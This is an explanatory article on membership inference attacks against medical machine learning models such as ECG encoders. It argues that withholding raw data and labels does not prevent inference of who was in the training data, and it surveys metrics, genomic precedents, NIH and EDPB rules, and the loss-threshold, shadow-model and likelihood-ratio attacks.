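# Withholding raw data and labels as a privacy control, and why it does not stop membership inference

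## What membership inference is and why taking part in training can be sensitive

Membership inference means deciding, from a machine learning model's behaviour, whether a given record or person was in its training data. Those in the training data are members, and all others are non-members. The attacker usually already has a copy of the record, so the attack reveals that the person contributed data, not what the record contains. Participation privacy means keeping that contribution secret. It matters a good deal in medicine, where developers train models on hospital records, scans and heart recordings, and the people in one dataset often share a diagnosis.

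Membership inference was used on genetic data before it was used on machine learning models. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that a statistical test could detect one person's DNA in a pooled sample, even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total. The same test worked on published summary figures from genetic studies. Anyone with a person's genotype from another source could check whether that person belonged to the group with the disease, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) quickly took such summaries off its public websites. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, a survey of more than a hundred papers, credit Shokri and colleagues with the first such attack on machine learning classifiers. That attack used only the models'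 predictions.

Several other attacks target the people behind a dataset. Re-identification links a record without a name to the person it describes. Attribute inference uses facts the attacker already has to fill in an unknown fact about someone in the training data, such as a diagnosis. Reconstruction recovers all or part of the training records. Membership inference yields only a yes or a no, but it can help an attacker carry out a worse attack. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes it as a building block for extracting training data.

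### Encoders, scores and interfaces

In supervised training, a developer gives the model records together with the right answers, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with diagnostic labels. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions closely match the labels. Self-supervised training needs no labels because the answers come from the recordings themselves. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways of doing this. One makes two altered copies of the same ten-second stretch of ECG and trains the model to produce similar representations for the copies and different ones for different stretches. The other hides parts of a recording and trains the model to fill them in.

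Both methods produce an encoder, a model that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for use in other tasks. A hospital might feed the embedding to a second program that looks for irregular rhythms, or use it to find patients with similar hearts. A score is a single number, such as a probability of disease, an anomaly score, or a reconstruction error, which measures how much the filled-in recording differs from the real one.

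The interface is what an outsider can send to a deployed model and what comes back. Listed from the least revealing to the most, the usual interfaces give an outsider:

1. a hard label, meaning the model's top answer with no indication of confidence;
2. a score for one input;
3. scores over repeated queries, for example on many stretches of one person's ECG, which the attacker can then combine;
4. an embedding for each input;
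5. the full weights, with which the attacker can run the model privately and inspect every step of its computation.

*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), which brings the various privacy attacks into one framework, uses "black-box" for access through queries alone and "white-box" for access to the weights. It also allows for an interface that stops answering after a set number of queries. Greater access gives an outsider more information, but it does not necessarily make attacks correspondingly more successful. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) report in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that attacks using the weights sometimes perform only marginally better than attacks using the outputs.

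### The membership game

Researchers define a successful attack using a game borrowed from cryptography. A referee tosses a fair coin to decide whether one patient's data go into the training set, keeping the rest of the data the same either way, and then trains the model. The attacker receives the patient's record and access to the model through one of the interfaces, and guesses whether the patient's data were included.

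*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven clinical datasets, uses this version. Its attacker wins by reliably telling apart two models that are identical except that only one was trained on the target record. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) set the game up differently. The referee trains the model first, then flips a coin to decide whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a new one from the same population. Because both kinds of record come from the same population, an attacker who never uses the model can only guess, and will be right half the time. Any accuracy above that measures what the model leaks.

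The risk that the game measures depends on how the patient's record is chosen. Salem and colleagues point out that a record drawn at random gives the average risk, a fixed record gives the risk to one individual, and a record the attacker chooses gives the worst case. People with unusual data can face a much higher risk than average.

*Study Reveals Privacy Risks in Medical AI* (2026), a plain-language account of the Knolle study from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), lists three things a real attacker needs: access to the target model, perhaps through a hospital network; a data point to test, perhaps from an earlier data theft; and computers running models built on the same type of data. Models that an attacker trains for comparison are called shadow models. The need for a data point is a real restriction, since someone who knows only a person's name cannot carry out the attack.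 But the attacker does not always need the full record. When Knolle and colleagues gave the attacker only part of it, such as one of the twelve leads of an ECG, the attack grew weaker overall, but some patients remained highly exposed.

A person may also have contributed many records. In a subject-level attack, the attacker tries to determine whether the person's data was used in training, and can pool evidence from everything available on them. Correctly identifying one record as training data is enough to show that the person took part.

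### Measuring how well an attack works

Most attacks give each candidate a score, which is higher for those who look more like members, and classify everyone above a threshold as a member. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members whom the attack detects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members whom it wrongly classifies as members. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as TPR minus FPR, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. An attack with a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.01 has an advantage of 0.29, and in the fair-coin game it is right 64.5% of the time.

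Lowering the threshold tends to raise both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). The AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that averages, such as accuracy and AUC, are the wrong way to judge privacy. They compare two imaginary attacks with the same average accuracy. Attack A perfectly identifies whether each of a known 0.1% of users was in the training data, and guesses at random on everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Attack B is useless, but Attack A violates the privacy of the users it identifies.

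Carlini and colleagues also found this problem in practice. A simple attack that labels an image a member when an image classifier's error on it is small reached 60% accuracy. But among the 1% of images that looked most like members, the attack was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members, and at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% it detected no members. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has a similar defect, because more than half of it typically comes from thresholds at which the attack mislabels over half of all non-members as members, and no attacker would rely on those thresholds. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low fixed FPR, such as 0.1% or less, and most later work has done so.

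Even that figure, when pooled over everyone in the dataset, can be low while some people remain at high risk. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset on random subsets of patients and calculated an AUC for each patient separately. For a single patient, the AUC is the chance that a model trained on the patient's record gives a higher confidence score than a model trained without it. Some patients had an AUC close to 1 while the pooled AUC stayed near 0.5, and the pooled TPR at an FPR of one in ten thousand did not reveal these patients either.

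### What a positive result is worth

TPR and FPR describe the attack. How far anyone should believe a particular accusation also depends on the base rate, which is the share of members among the people whom the attacker tests. If that share is p, the probability that an accused person really is a member is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Take the attack with a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.01, and run it on 100,000 candidates.

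| Members among the candidates | Members accused | Non-members accused | Probability that an accused person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (50,000) | 15,000 | 500 | 97% |
| 1% (1,000) | 300 | 990 | 23% |
| 0.1% (100) | 30 | 999 | 3% |

The attack performs the same in all three rows. A positive result always multiplies the odds of membership by 30 (0.30 divided by 0.01), but odds that start at 1 to 999 rise only to 30 to 999.

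Most published evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the top row. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues object that the numbers are seldom equal in situations where exposure would cause harm. In their example, the members are patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic, and the non-members are the rest of the city. Jebreel and Sánchez reran LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' attack and still the standard benchmark, with members making up 10% or less of the candidates. They also used models trained to avoid overfitting and thresholds that a real attacker could have set. The share of accusations that were correct often dropped from near-perfect to much lower.

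*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) counts an attack as reliable only if at least 95% of its accusations are correct. If 1% of candidates are members and the attack has a true-positive rate of 0.30, its false-positive rate must be no higher than about 0.016%, or one false accusation for roughly every 6,000 non-members. This is the practical reason to test attacks at very low false-positive rates.

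The base rate also depends on what the attacker already knows. For an attacker who tests a whole city, it is near the bottom of the table, but for one who knows that the target attended a certain clinic, and that the clinic trained its model on about half of its patients, it is about 50%, at the top of the table.

### What participation can reveal

The researchers in Munich illustrate the harm with a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test alone does not show whether someone has a disease, but the training data for this model come from cancer patients, so an attacker who proves that a particular test was among them learns something that the test result does not contain. Knolle and colleagues write that a successful attack "reveals that an individual has cancer". MCML says more cautiously that the patient is more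 likely to have cancer or to have had it. That wording is better because the attack can be wrong and the patient may have recovered long ago. Knolle adds a hypothetical case in which a patient who recovered years ago applies for supplemental insurance. The insurer has obtained the information through a third party, and the patient pays a higher premium without ever learning why.

How much membership reveals depends on who is in the training set. Knolle and colleagues accept that it may be harmless for a model trained on a general population. If the training data came from a single hospital, membership reveals where a person went for care, which *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) counts as sensitive. For ECG encoders, Wang and colleagues add that membership can reveal enrolment in a study or association with a stigmatised condition. *Protecting patient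 privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) makes the same point about models that analyse tissue samples, where everyone in the cohort may have cancer.

Jebreel and colleagues doubt that much of this is a real threat. They argue that if the training data cover an entire population, membership is no secret. If the data cover only part of it, somebody outside the training set may match everything the attacker knows about the target, so the target can plausibly deny having taken part. They conclude that the attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions, and that fear of them can lead developers to adopt defences that reduce accuracy.

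The argument from deniability is strong when the attacker knows only an age, a sex and a postcode. It is much weaker for an ECG, because heart recordings differ enough between people to serve as biometric identification, as Wang and colleagues note, and it is hard to imagine a second patient with the same trace. The argument also does not rule out harm in a single-disease cohort. Even Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing membership in a mental health study or an addiction programme can violate privacy with no further attribute to infer. Their objection still holds where the attack wrongly identifies too many people as members, given the base rate.

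Experience with genetic data gives the sceptics some support. A decade after the NIH withdrew its summaries, *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (NIH, 2018) reported no known case of anyone using them to match a person to a study, except in research meant to show that it could be done. The agency judged the risk to participants to be low and reopened access, though not for every study. *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, from the NIH's genome institute (NHGRI), describes support for extra protection where participants come from isolated populations or have rare or stigmatising traits.

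## What withholding raw data and labels protects, and what it leaves open

NIH gives such groups extra protection through controlled access, which requires researchers to apply before they can see the summaries. Many organisations that train models on medical records go further, keeping the recordings and diagnoses on their own servers and letting outsiders see only scores or embeddings.

The argument that withholding raw data and labels protects participants is persuasive. The dataset is the only list of who took part, so someone who cannot open it seems unable to learn who is in it. What is released also seems to contain too little information to identify anyone. A ten-second, twelve-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second contains 60,000 measurements, while an embedding may contain a few hundred numbers and a score is a single number. Neither the embedding nor the score includes a waveform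 or the name of a disease, and the model's weights reflect thousands of patients at once.

### Where the belief appears in practice

De-identification is the most familiar form of withholding. Under US health privacy rules, a hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 listed identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. A draft policy on research data (NIH, 2025) would require one or the other for human genomic data. It would also require that neither repository staff nor later users can readily identify the participants.

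Under the same draft, a controlled-access repository must review each request in advance, check the requester's identity, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a recognised security standard. A website that only requires users to register does not qualify. Britain has a similar system, and in July 2026 the government published guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, on how such data should reach approved users.

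An organisation can also share a model in place of its data. A hospital that cannot release its ECGs might release an encoder, or put one behind a web service. Imputation servers are an older equivalent in genetics. They fill in parts of a genome that a cheap test did not measure. Researchers upload partial genomes, and the server completes them by comparing them with a reference panel of complete genomes, which the researchers never see. NIH currently allows its approved users to run controlled-access data through these servers only in limited cases. It is considering whether to let them operate their own servers, on condition that they protect the panel from "attacks specific to imputation servers", so it evidently does not consider hiding the panel sufficient.

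Federated learning applies the same idea to training. Each hospital trains on its own records and sends only the resulting weight changes to a coordinator, who combines them into one model. In comments on the draft policy, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) recommended federated methods and secure enclaves, in which researchers analyse data inside a protected computing environment. AMIA (2026) also urged NIH to support AI development within controlled-access environments.

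### What the control stops

Withholding raw data and labels prevents outsiders from copying the dataset in bulk, which matters because an organisation cannot recall data once strangers have copies. It also prevents them from matching a record's birth date, sex and postcode against another database to find a name, and from reading the diagnoses directly.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, partly supports this view in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It considers identification most likely to succeed against detailed records of individuals, and less likely against averages. It also gives access controls some legal weight by treating only authorised users as reasonably likely to gain access where security is appropriate.

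But the EDPB adds that restricting access does not by itself make data anonymous. An organisation must still examine what people with access could work out. For a deployed model, that means everyone who can query it.

### Why membership inference gets through

An attack on an ECG model might go as follows.

1. The attacker obtains a copy of the target's ECG from somewhere else, such as another clinic, a stolen file or the target's own phone.
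2. The attacker sends this copy to the model through the ordinary interface.
3. The attacker compares the output with what a model that had never trained on the recording would be expected to return. Training reduces the model's error on the training records, so the model often fits them slightly better than similar new ones.
4. If the output looks more like that of a model trained on the recording, the attacker concludes that the target took part.

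The attacker does not use the hospital's stored copy in any of these steps. Withholding that copy stops someone who wants to obtain the record, but this attacker already has the record and wants to know whether it was used to train the model.

Removing names fails for the same reason. The attacker already knows whose ECG they hold, so they don't need the hospital's copy to carry a name. De-identification can hinder the attack if it changes the recording itself, for example by coarsening the values, because the attacker's copy then no longer matches what the model trained on. Federated learning keeps each hospital's records on site during training, but the finished model is still trained on all of them, and anyone who can query it can test for membership. A coordinator who receives each hospital's updates can use those as additional evidence.

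The EDPB gives a test for whether an inference about someone depends on their data. Let D be the original dataset and A the process that turns it into something releasable. Suppose D includes records about John Smith, and let D′ be the same dataset with all of his records removed. An inference about Smith that works equally well from A(D) and A(D′) rests on general knowledge about people like him, while one that works only from A(D) rests on his own data.

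If A trains a model, this is nearly the same comparison as in the membership game, where a referee trains a model with or without one patient's data. Keeping D secret changes neither A(D) nor A(D′). To hide whether a patient's data was used, an organisation has to make the two models harder to tell apart or limit what outsiders can see of them.

### Three meanings of "withholding labels"

Organisations that say they withhold labels may be describing any of three arrangements, and each removes something different.

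**Hiding the training labels** keeps outsiders from reading the diagnoses attached to the training records. It also hinders an attacker who wants to measure the model's error on the target's record, because that calculation needs the correct diagnosis. But the attacker often has the diagnosis, since it may be in their own copy of the record, or a cardiologist could read it from the trace. Some attacks don't need the diagnosis and use only the model's confidence.

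**Hiding the predicted labels** means leaving the model's diagnosis out of its reply, for example by returning only an embedding or an anomaly score. This prevents users from reading a diagnosis directly from the output and rules out attacks that need the predicted label, but the attacker still has the embedding or the score. Returning the label and hiding the score does not rule out membership inference either, because some attacks use only the predicted label.

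Developers train self-supervised encoders **without labels** such as diagnoses, so the weights cannot have memorised which diagnosis belongs to which record. An attacker cannot exploit the model's error on the diagnosis, because the model does not predict one. But the recordings do enter training, and an attacker can look for signs that the model handles the target's recording unusually well.

None of the three removes information that comes from how the organisation chose its patients. If a hospital trains an encoder only on people with heart failure, anyone who learns that a person was in the training set can infer that the person has heart failure, even if the hospital trained without diagnoses and deleted all its labels.

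### What happened with genetic data

Before 2008, geneticists commonly assumed that a summary of data from hundreds or thousands of people hid the individuals in it. Studies published how common a given DNA letter was among their participants at each of many positions in the genome, and kept the individual genomes private.

Homer and colleagues' test needs only those published frequencies, the target's own genotype and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position, let Y be the target's value, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 for no copies, one copy or two copies of the letter. Let P be its frequency in the reference population and M its frequency in the study. The test computes

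D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|,

which is positive when the target is closer to the study than to the reference population.

In a study of 1,000 people, a participant with two copies of a letter whose frequency is 0.5 raises the study's frequency to about 0.5005, so D is about 0.0005. That difference is not useful by itself, because chance alone typically moves the frequency by about 0.01. But chance moves it up at some positions and down at others, while the participant's DNA always moves M towards Y. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of positions therefore cancels most of the chance differences and leaves the participant's effect. Homer and colleagues demonstrated this in simulations and then with real mixtures of DNA. The smallest contributions they detected were about the size of one person's share in a study of 1,000.

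Later work showed that an attacker doesn't even need frequencies. A genetic "beacon" is a web server that only answers, yes or no, whether anyone in its database has a particular letter at a particular position. Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante, in *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (2015), tested whether an attacker with someone's genome could use those replies to tell whether that person was in the database. If the person is there, the beacon should answer yes for every letter they carry, apart from sequencing errors. Otherwise, it will sometimes answer no for their rarer letters.

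In their simulations, 5,000 questions were enough to identify a member of a beacon containing 1,000 people. In a beacon they built from the genomes of 65 Europeans, 250 were enough. They also detected a real person's genome in an existing public beacon with 1,000 questions. A beacon gives only one bit per answer and no access to any record, which is close to the most restrictive interface anyone could design, but it still leaked membership to someone who could ask enough questions.

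NIH first tightened access and later loosened it. When it withdrew the summaries, it already had a two-tier access system under its 2007 policy on genetic association studies. In 2014 it replaced that policy with a broader one that covered more types of data, as *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules* from The Scientist reported. In its December 2025 draft, seven years after reopening most summaries, NIH named genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need controls. It had accepted the remaining risk, even though nobody had shown that Homer and colleagues were wrong.

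### How US rules treat models

A trained model is also a summary of many people's data, but NIH has been much stricter with some models than with tables of frequencies. On 28 March 2025 it issued a notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, for researchers with access to its controlled genomic data. NIH counts a generative model trained on that data, including the model's parameters, as a "data derivative", so the same transfer restrictions apply to it as to the data. Researchers may continue developing such models if NIH has approved the use, but may share them only with collaborators who also have approval. They may not keep the models when the project closes, although they can apply to renew a project that is about to expire.

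This directly rejects the idea that a model is a safe substitute for its data. NIH says it is concerned that sharing or keeping such a model may disclose the controlled-access data. The notice does not mention classifiers or encoders, though membership inference works on those too. A rule written to stop models from reproducing genomes may not cover a model that returns one score.

Two months later, NIH opened a consultation, *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), and described the restrictions as a temporary pause. NIH asked how serious the risks of leakage are and which privacy technologies can reduce memorisation and later leakage. The only attack it named as an example was membership inference. The consultation closed on 16 July 2025.

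NIH's draft policy of December 2025 contains no rule for generative models. It lists eleven types of human data that would need controlled access, including genomic data, biometric identifiers and personal health data. For other data, institutions would consider whether the data are sensitive, whether consent or law limits their use, and whether someone could re-identify the participants. NIH took comments until 18 March 2026 and published them as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). It does not appear to have adopted a final policy since, or to have issued the guidance on models that it promised in March 2025. If it has done neither, the temporary pause still applies.

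### How European rules treat models

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so it does not apply to a model that is anonymous. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data.

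The EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It reasoned that information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, in a different mathematical form but still recoverable, so authorities should judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Both assessments must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

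The EDPB gives membership in the training data as an example of what someone may be able to infer from a model "in realistic scenarios", and lists membership inference among the attacks a developer might test for. It cautions that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. An authority may expect less testing of an internal model that only employees can use than of a public one. But a developer cannot rely entirely on a narrow interface, because the assessment must also consider direct access to the model.

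The two likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning for every person in the training data. This standard is demanding because, as Knolle and colleagues found, a few patients can be highly exposed while the average looks safe. A developer who reports only a pooled AUC near 0.5 has not shown that the model meets it. The developer must also demonstrate compliance, and if an authority cannot confirm from the documents that effective measures were taken, it may find that the developer has breached this duty.

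The EDPB went further in the anonymisation guidelines it adopted in draft on 7 July 2026. It proposed three criteria for anonymous data: no record should be unique to one person, nobody should be able to link the data to other information about the same person, and nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual from it. Membership inference falls under the third. In the EDPB's example, someone analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset and works out that Alex was in the original data. Because that data came from members of a rowing club, they learn that Alex is a member. The EDPB applies the third criterion to AI models too, since a user can query a model with facts about a person and learn something new about them.

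Failing one criterion does not automatically make a dataset or a model personal data, but it does require further analysis. An attack's result must also be reliable enough for someone to act on. The EDPB does not count an attempt to infer the salaries of everyone in a large organisation as effective if it succeeds for only one employee and there is no way of knowing which one. It would count an attack that reliably picks out a single person, even if it failed on everyone else. Carlini and colleagues argue against judging attacks by average accuracy for the same reason.

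The public consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain* from the law firm Hunton, so the details may change. A developer in Europe can already expect an authority to care more about what someone could learn from the model than about who can see the training data.

### Does the attacker learn anything new?

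The obvious objection is that an attacker who already holds someone's medical record has little left to discover, and doesn't need the model to harm that person with what the record contains.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that developers should measure leakage against how much the attacker must already know. A model is dangerous if it reveals an HIV diagnosis to someone who knows only the patient's age, but if it predicts the same diagnosis from fifty entries in the patient's record, it may only be making the inference a competent doctor would make.

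The researchers tested EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. Its training data, a large set of de-identified hospital records called MIMIC-IV, is available to researchers, so they knew which patients were members. They gave the model either basic demographic facts or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of a patient's record, after removing any codes directly related to the sensitive diagnosis. They then sampled many possible continuations and checked how often that diagnosis appeared. The AUC in this table is the chance that a patient with the diagnosis received a higher predicted probability than a patient without it. The number in brackets is how many patients the researchers flagged because the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of their continuations.

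| What the attacker supplies | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.548 (0) | 0.622 (0) | 0.604 (0) |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 (6) | 0.706 (49) | 0.669 (8) |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 (8) | 0.719 (41) | 0.681 (11) |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 (23) | 0.751 (162) | 0.724 (202) |

The researchers flagged nobody using demographics alone, but with 50 codes they flagged up to 202 patients in a category. Of the flagged patients, 41% to 72% had the diagnosis, but they made up at most 11% of all patients who had it.

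AUC can rise without memorisation, since anyone would guess better from a longer history. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is a reasonable inference. It was harder to explain why the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations when given little more than the record of a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls and was soon discharged. To test whether the model had memorised patients or learned general patterns, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a prediction disappears after a small change to a personal detail, the model has probably memorised an individual. In the two cases they show in detail, the predictions stayed much the same for people of similar ages, which suggests the model was using general patterns.

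They also tried membership inference directly, on 10,000 samples from the training and test groups. Their attack scored each patient by the probabilities that the model gave to the least likely codes in the record, on the theory that these probabilities are higher for records the model trained on. Patients in the training data scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though the attacker supplied 1,024 tokens of each patient's history. In a separate test, classifiers trained to infer sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings did no better than chance.

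These results are reassuring only about one model and a few fairly simple attacks. The membership test used no shadow models and reported one distribution for the whole group, so it could have missed a minority of exposed patients. The embedding result is also odd, because the same model predicted these diagnoses with an AUC above 0.7 when it generated continuations from 50 codes. If the classifiers could not recover that much general medical knowledge from the embeddings, they may have been too weak to find memorised details.

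The objection's larger problem is that it treats membership as the same kind of fact as those already in the record. Tonekaboni and colleagues write that detecting membership is not by itself a privacy risk, especially if the training data were de-identified. They would be concerned if the information the attacker supplied could identify one person. An ECG or 1,024 tokens of someone's medical history nearly always can.

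Membership adds a fact about the cohort that may not appear in the record, as in the immunotherapy example. Suppose an insurer has routine ECGs from 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were patients at an addiction clinic that trained a model on its recordings, and another 1,000 have an addiction but never went to the clinic. Before the attack, each person's chance of having an addiction is 2%. With the earlier attack's TPR of 0.30 and FPR of 0.01, a positive result raises it to about 24%, provided that false positives are no more common among people with an addiction. That is far from proof, but it could be enough for an insurer to charge more or ask awkward questions.

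Knowing that someone is in a dataset can also make other inferences possible. In one of the EDPB's examples, an institute publishes counts of diagnoses grouped by sex, year of birth and part of the postcode. A neighbour who knows all three facts about someone still can't be certain of the diagnosis, because that person may not be in the data. Once the neighbour knows that the person is included, the counts can reveal the diagnosis. In a related example, a research institute judges its data safe from this kind of linkage partly because nobody likely to see the data knows who took part. If the institute also put a model trained on those patients online, a successful membership inference attack could make that assumption false.

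The objection is right about some attackers, such as a cardiologist who treats the patient and knows about the study, and so gains nothing. But people other than a patient's doctors can also have a copy of the record. The EDPB lists partners, colleagues, rogue employees, unethical companies and criminals among those who might try to identify a person or help someone else do it. The EDPB also warns organisations against assuming that such people lack a motive, since motives are hard to prove and can change.

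## How scores reveal who was in the training data

A model's scores reveal which records it trained on because it tends to do slightly better on them. For each training record, the developer's software measures how far the model's output is from the right answer (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The software usually goes through the whole dataset many times. Some of the improvement carries over to similar records from other people, but some applies only to the training record itself.

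A model might give the correct diagnosis a probability of 88% if it had trained on a patient's ECG, but 73% if it had not. Attackers can look for similar differences in other scores, including the reconstruction errors and consistency scores of ECG encoders.

### The loss threshold

In 2017 Yeom and colleagues analysed the simplest attack that uses this difference, which classifies a record as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it is small.

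They also proved how much one version of the attack gains from overfitting, which is when a model performs better on its training data than on new data. Suppose the loss can never exceed B, and the attacker calls each record a non-member with probability loss/B. If the average loss is L_in on members and L_out on non-members, then

TPR = 1 − L_in/B and FPR = 1 − L_out/B,

so the attacker's advantage is (L_out − L_in)/B. Developers already measure the difference between L_out and L_in to check for overfitting.

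If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the attack calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The attack's advantage is the model's accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on new ones. Carlini and colleagues trained a photograph classifier with a gap of 8 percentage points, which gives the attack a 54% success rate in the fair-coin game. The loss threshold attack did better on the same model, at 60%, because it also uses the model's confidence.

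Models that predict a quantity also leak membership in this way. Yeom and colleagues considered a model whose errors follow a normal distribution, with a wider spread on new records than on training records. By their formula, if the spread is twice as wide on new records, the attacker's advantage is 0.32. Developers often publish these spreads with the model, and the attacker can use them to set the threshold.

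A small gap between training and test performance doesn't prove that a model is private. Yeom and colleagues built a training procedure that uses a secret key to derive extra, meaningless examples from the real records and adds them to the dataset. The finished model performs almost normally, but anyone with the key can derive the meaningless inputs for a person's record and check whether the model gives the planted answers. This procedure is designed to leak, so it is little evidence of how often ordinary training does. But Carlini and colleagues also found that a smaller gap didn't mean less leakage in models they trained normally. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, was 90% accurate on new images, and their classifier for ImageNet, a larger and harder set, was 65% accurate. Both were perfect on their training images, so the gap was 10 points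 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for ImageNet, but the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack at low false-positive rates.

### Shadow models

The loss threshold requires the attacker to decide how small a loss is suspicious. A year before Yeom and colleagues' paper, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, proposed learning this from examples:

1. The attacker collects records similar to those in the target model's training data.
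2. The attacker trains several shadow models on different portions of these records, using the same kind of software as the target's developer.
3. The attacker sends each shadow model some records it trained on and some it didn't, and marks the outputs "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains another model to tell the two kinds of output apart, and applies it to the target model's output for the record in question.

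The attacker may not need real records for this. Shokri and colleagues also generated artificial ones by starting with a random record, changing it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raised the target model's confidence.

"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested a membership inference attack on models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. The researchers did not know what kind of model either service used. On records of retail purchases, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's. When the attack was built using only artificial records, its accuracy against Google's models was still 90%. Accuracy was over 70% against a model trained on hospital discharge records from Texas.

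These averages overstate what the attack can do to an individual. When Carlini and colleagues reran it on a CIFAR-10 model, it was right 59.6% of the time but detected only 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack compares the model's output on a record with its usual output on members and non-members of the same class, without estimating what output to expect for that particular record.

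### The likelihood-ratio test

Any competent model will give the correct label a high probability on an easy ECG, such as a textbook case of an irregular rhythm, whether or not it trained on that patient. Other ECGs are so hard that a model may do poorly even after training on them. Using a single score threshold to infer membership therefore wrongly identifies patients with easy ECGs as part of the training data and misses patients with hard ECGs who were in it.

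Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, estimates separately for each record what the score should be with and without it in the training data. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the target's record and half without, and records the probability p that each gives to the correct answer. The attacker then converts each probability to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because logits, unlike probabilities, approximately follow a normal distribution, and estimates the mean and standard deviation of the logits for each group of models. Finally, the attacker queries the real model once and checks which group's distribution its logit fits better.

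Suppose that models trained without a patient's ECG give logits with a mean of 1.0, and models trained with it give a mean of 2.0. These correspond to the 73% and 88% above. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the real model returns 2.1. The likelihood ratio is the height of the "with" curve at 2.1 divided by the height of the "without" curve:

exp(−(2.1 − 2.0)² / (2 × 0.5²)) / exp(−(2.1 − 1.0)² / (2 × 0.5²)) = exp(−0.02) / exp(−2.42) ≈ 11.

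The score is about 11 times more likely if the patient was a member than if they were not. If the attacker started at even odds, the probability of membership rises to 92%. If only 1% of candidates are members, the probability rises to 10%.

A second patient has an easier ECG, for which the mean score is 2.0 when the record is left out of training and 2.2 when it is included. A score of 2.1 is equally far from both means, so the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing. The loss threshold would treat the two patients identically.

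The next table shows how the three attacks performed in Carlini and colleagues' tests. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs with a hundred categories.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a trained classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
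| Likelihood-ratio test (LiRA) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attacks' accuracies are fairly close, but only LiRA detects many members while rarely misclassifying non-members as members. It detected a much smaller share of members, 1.4%, on a small language model.

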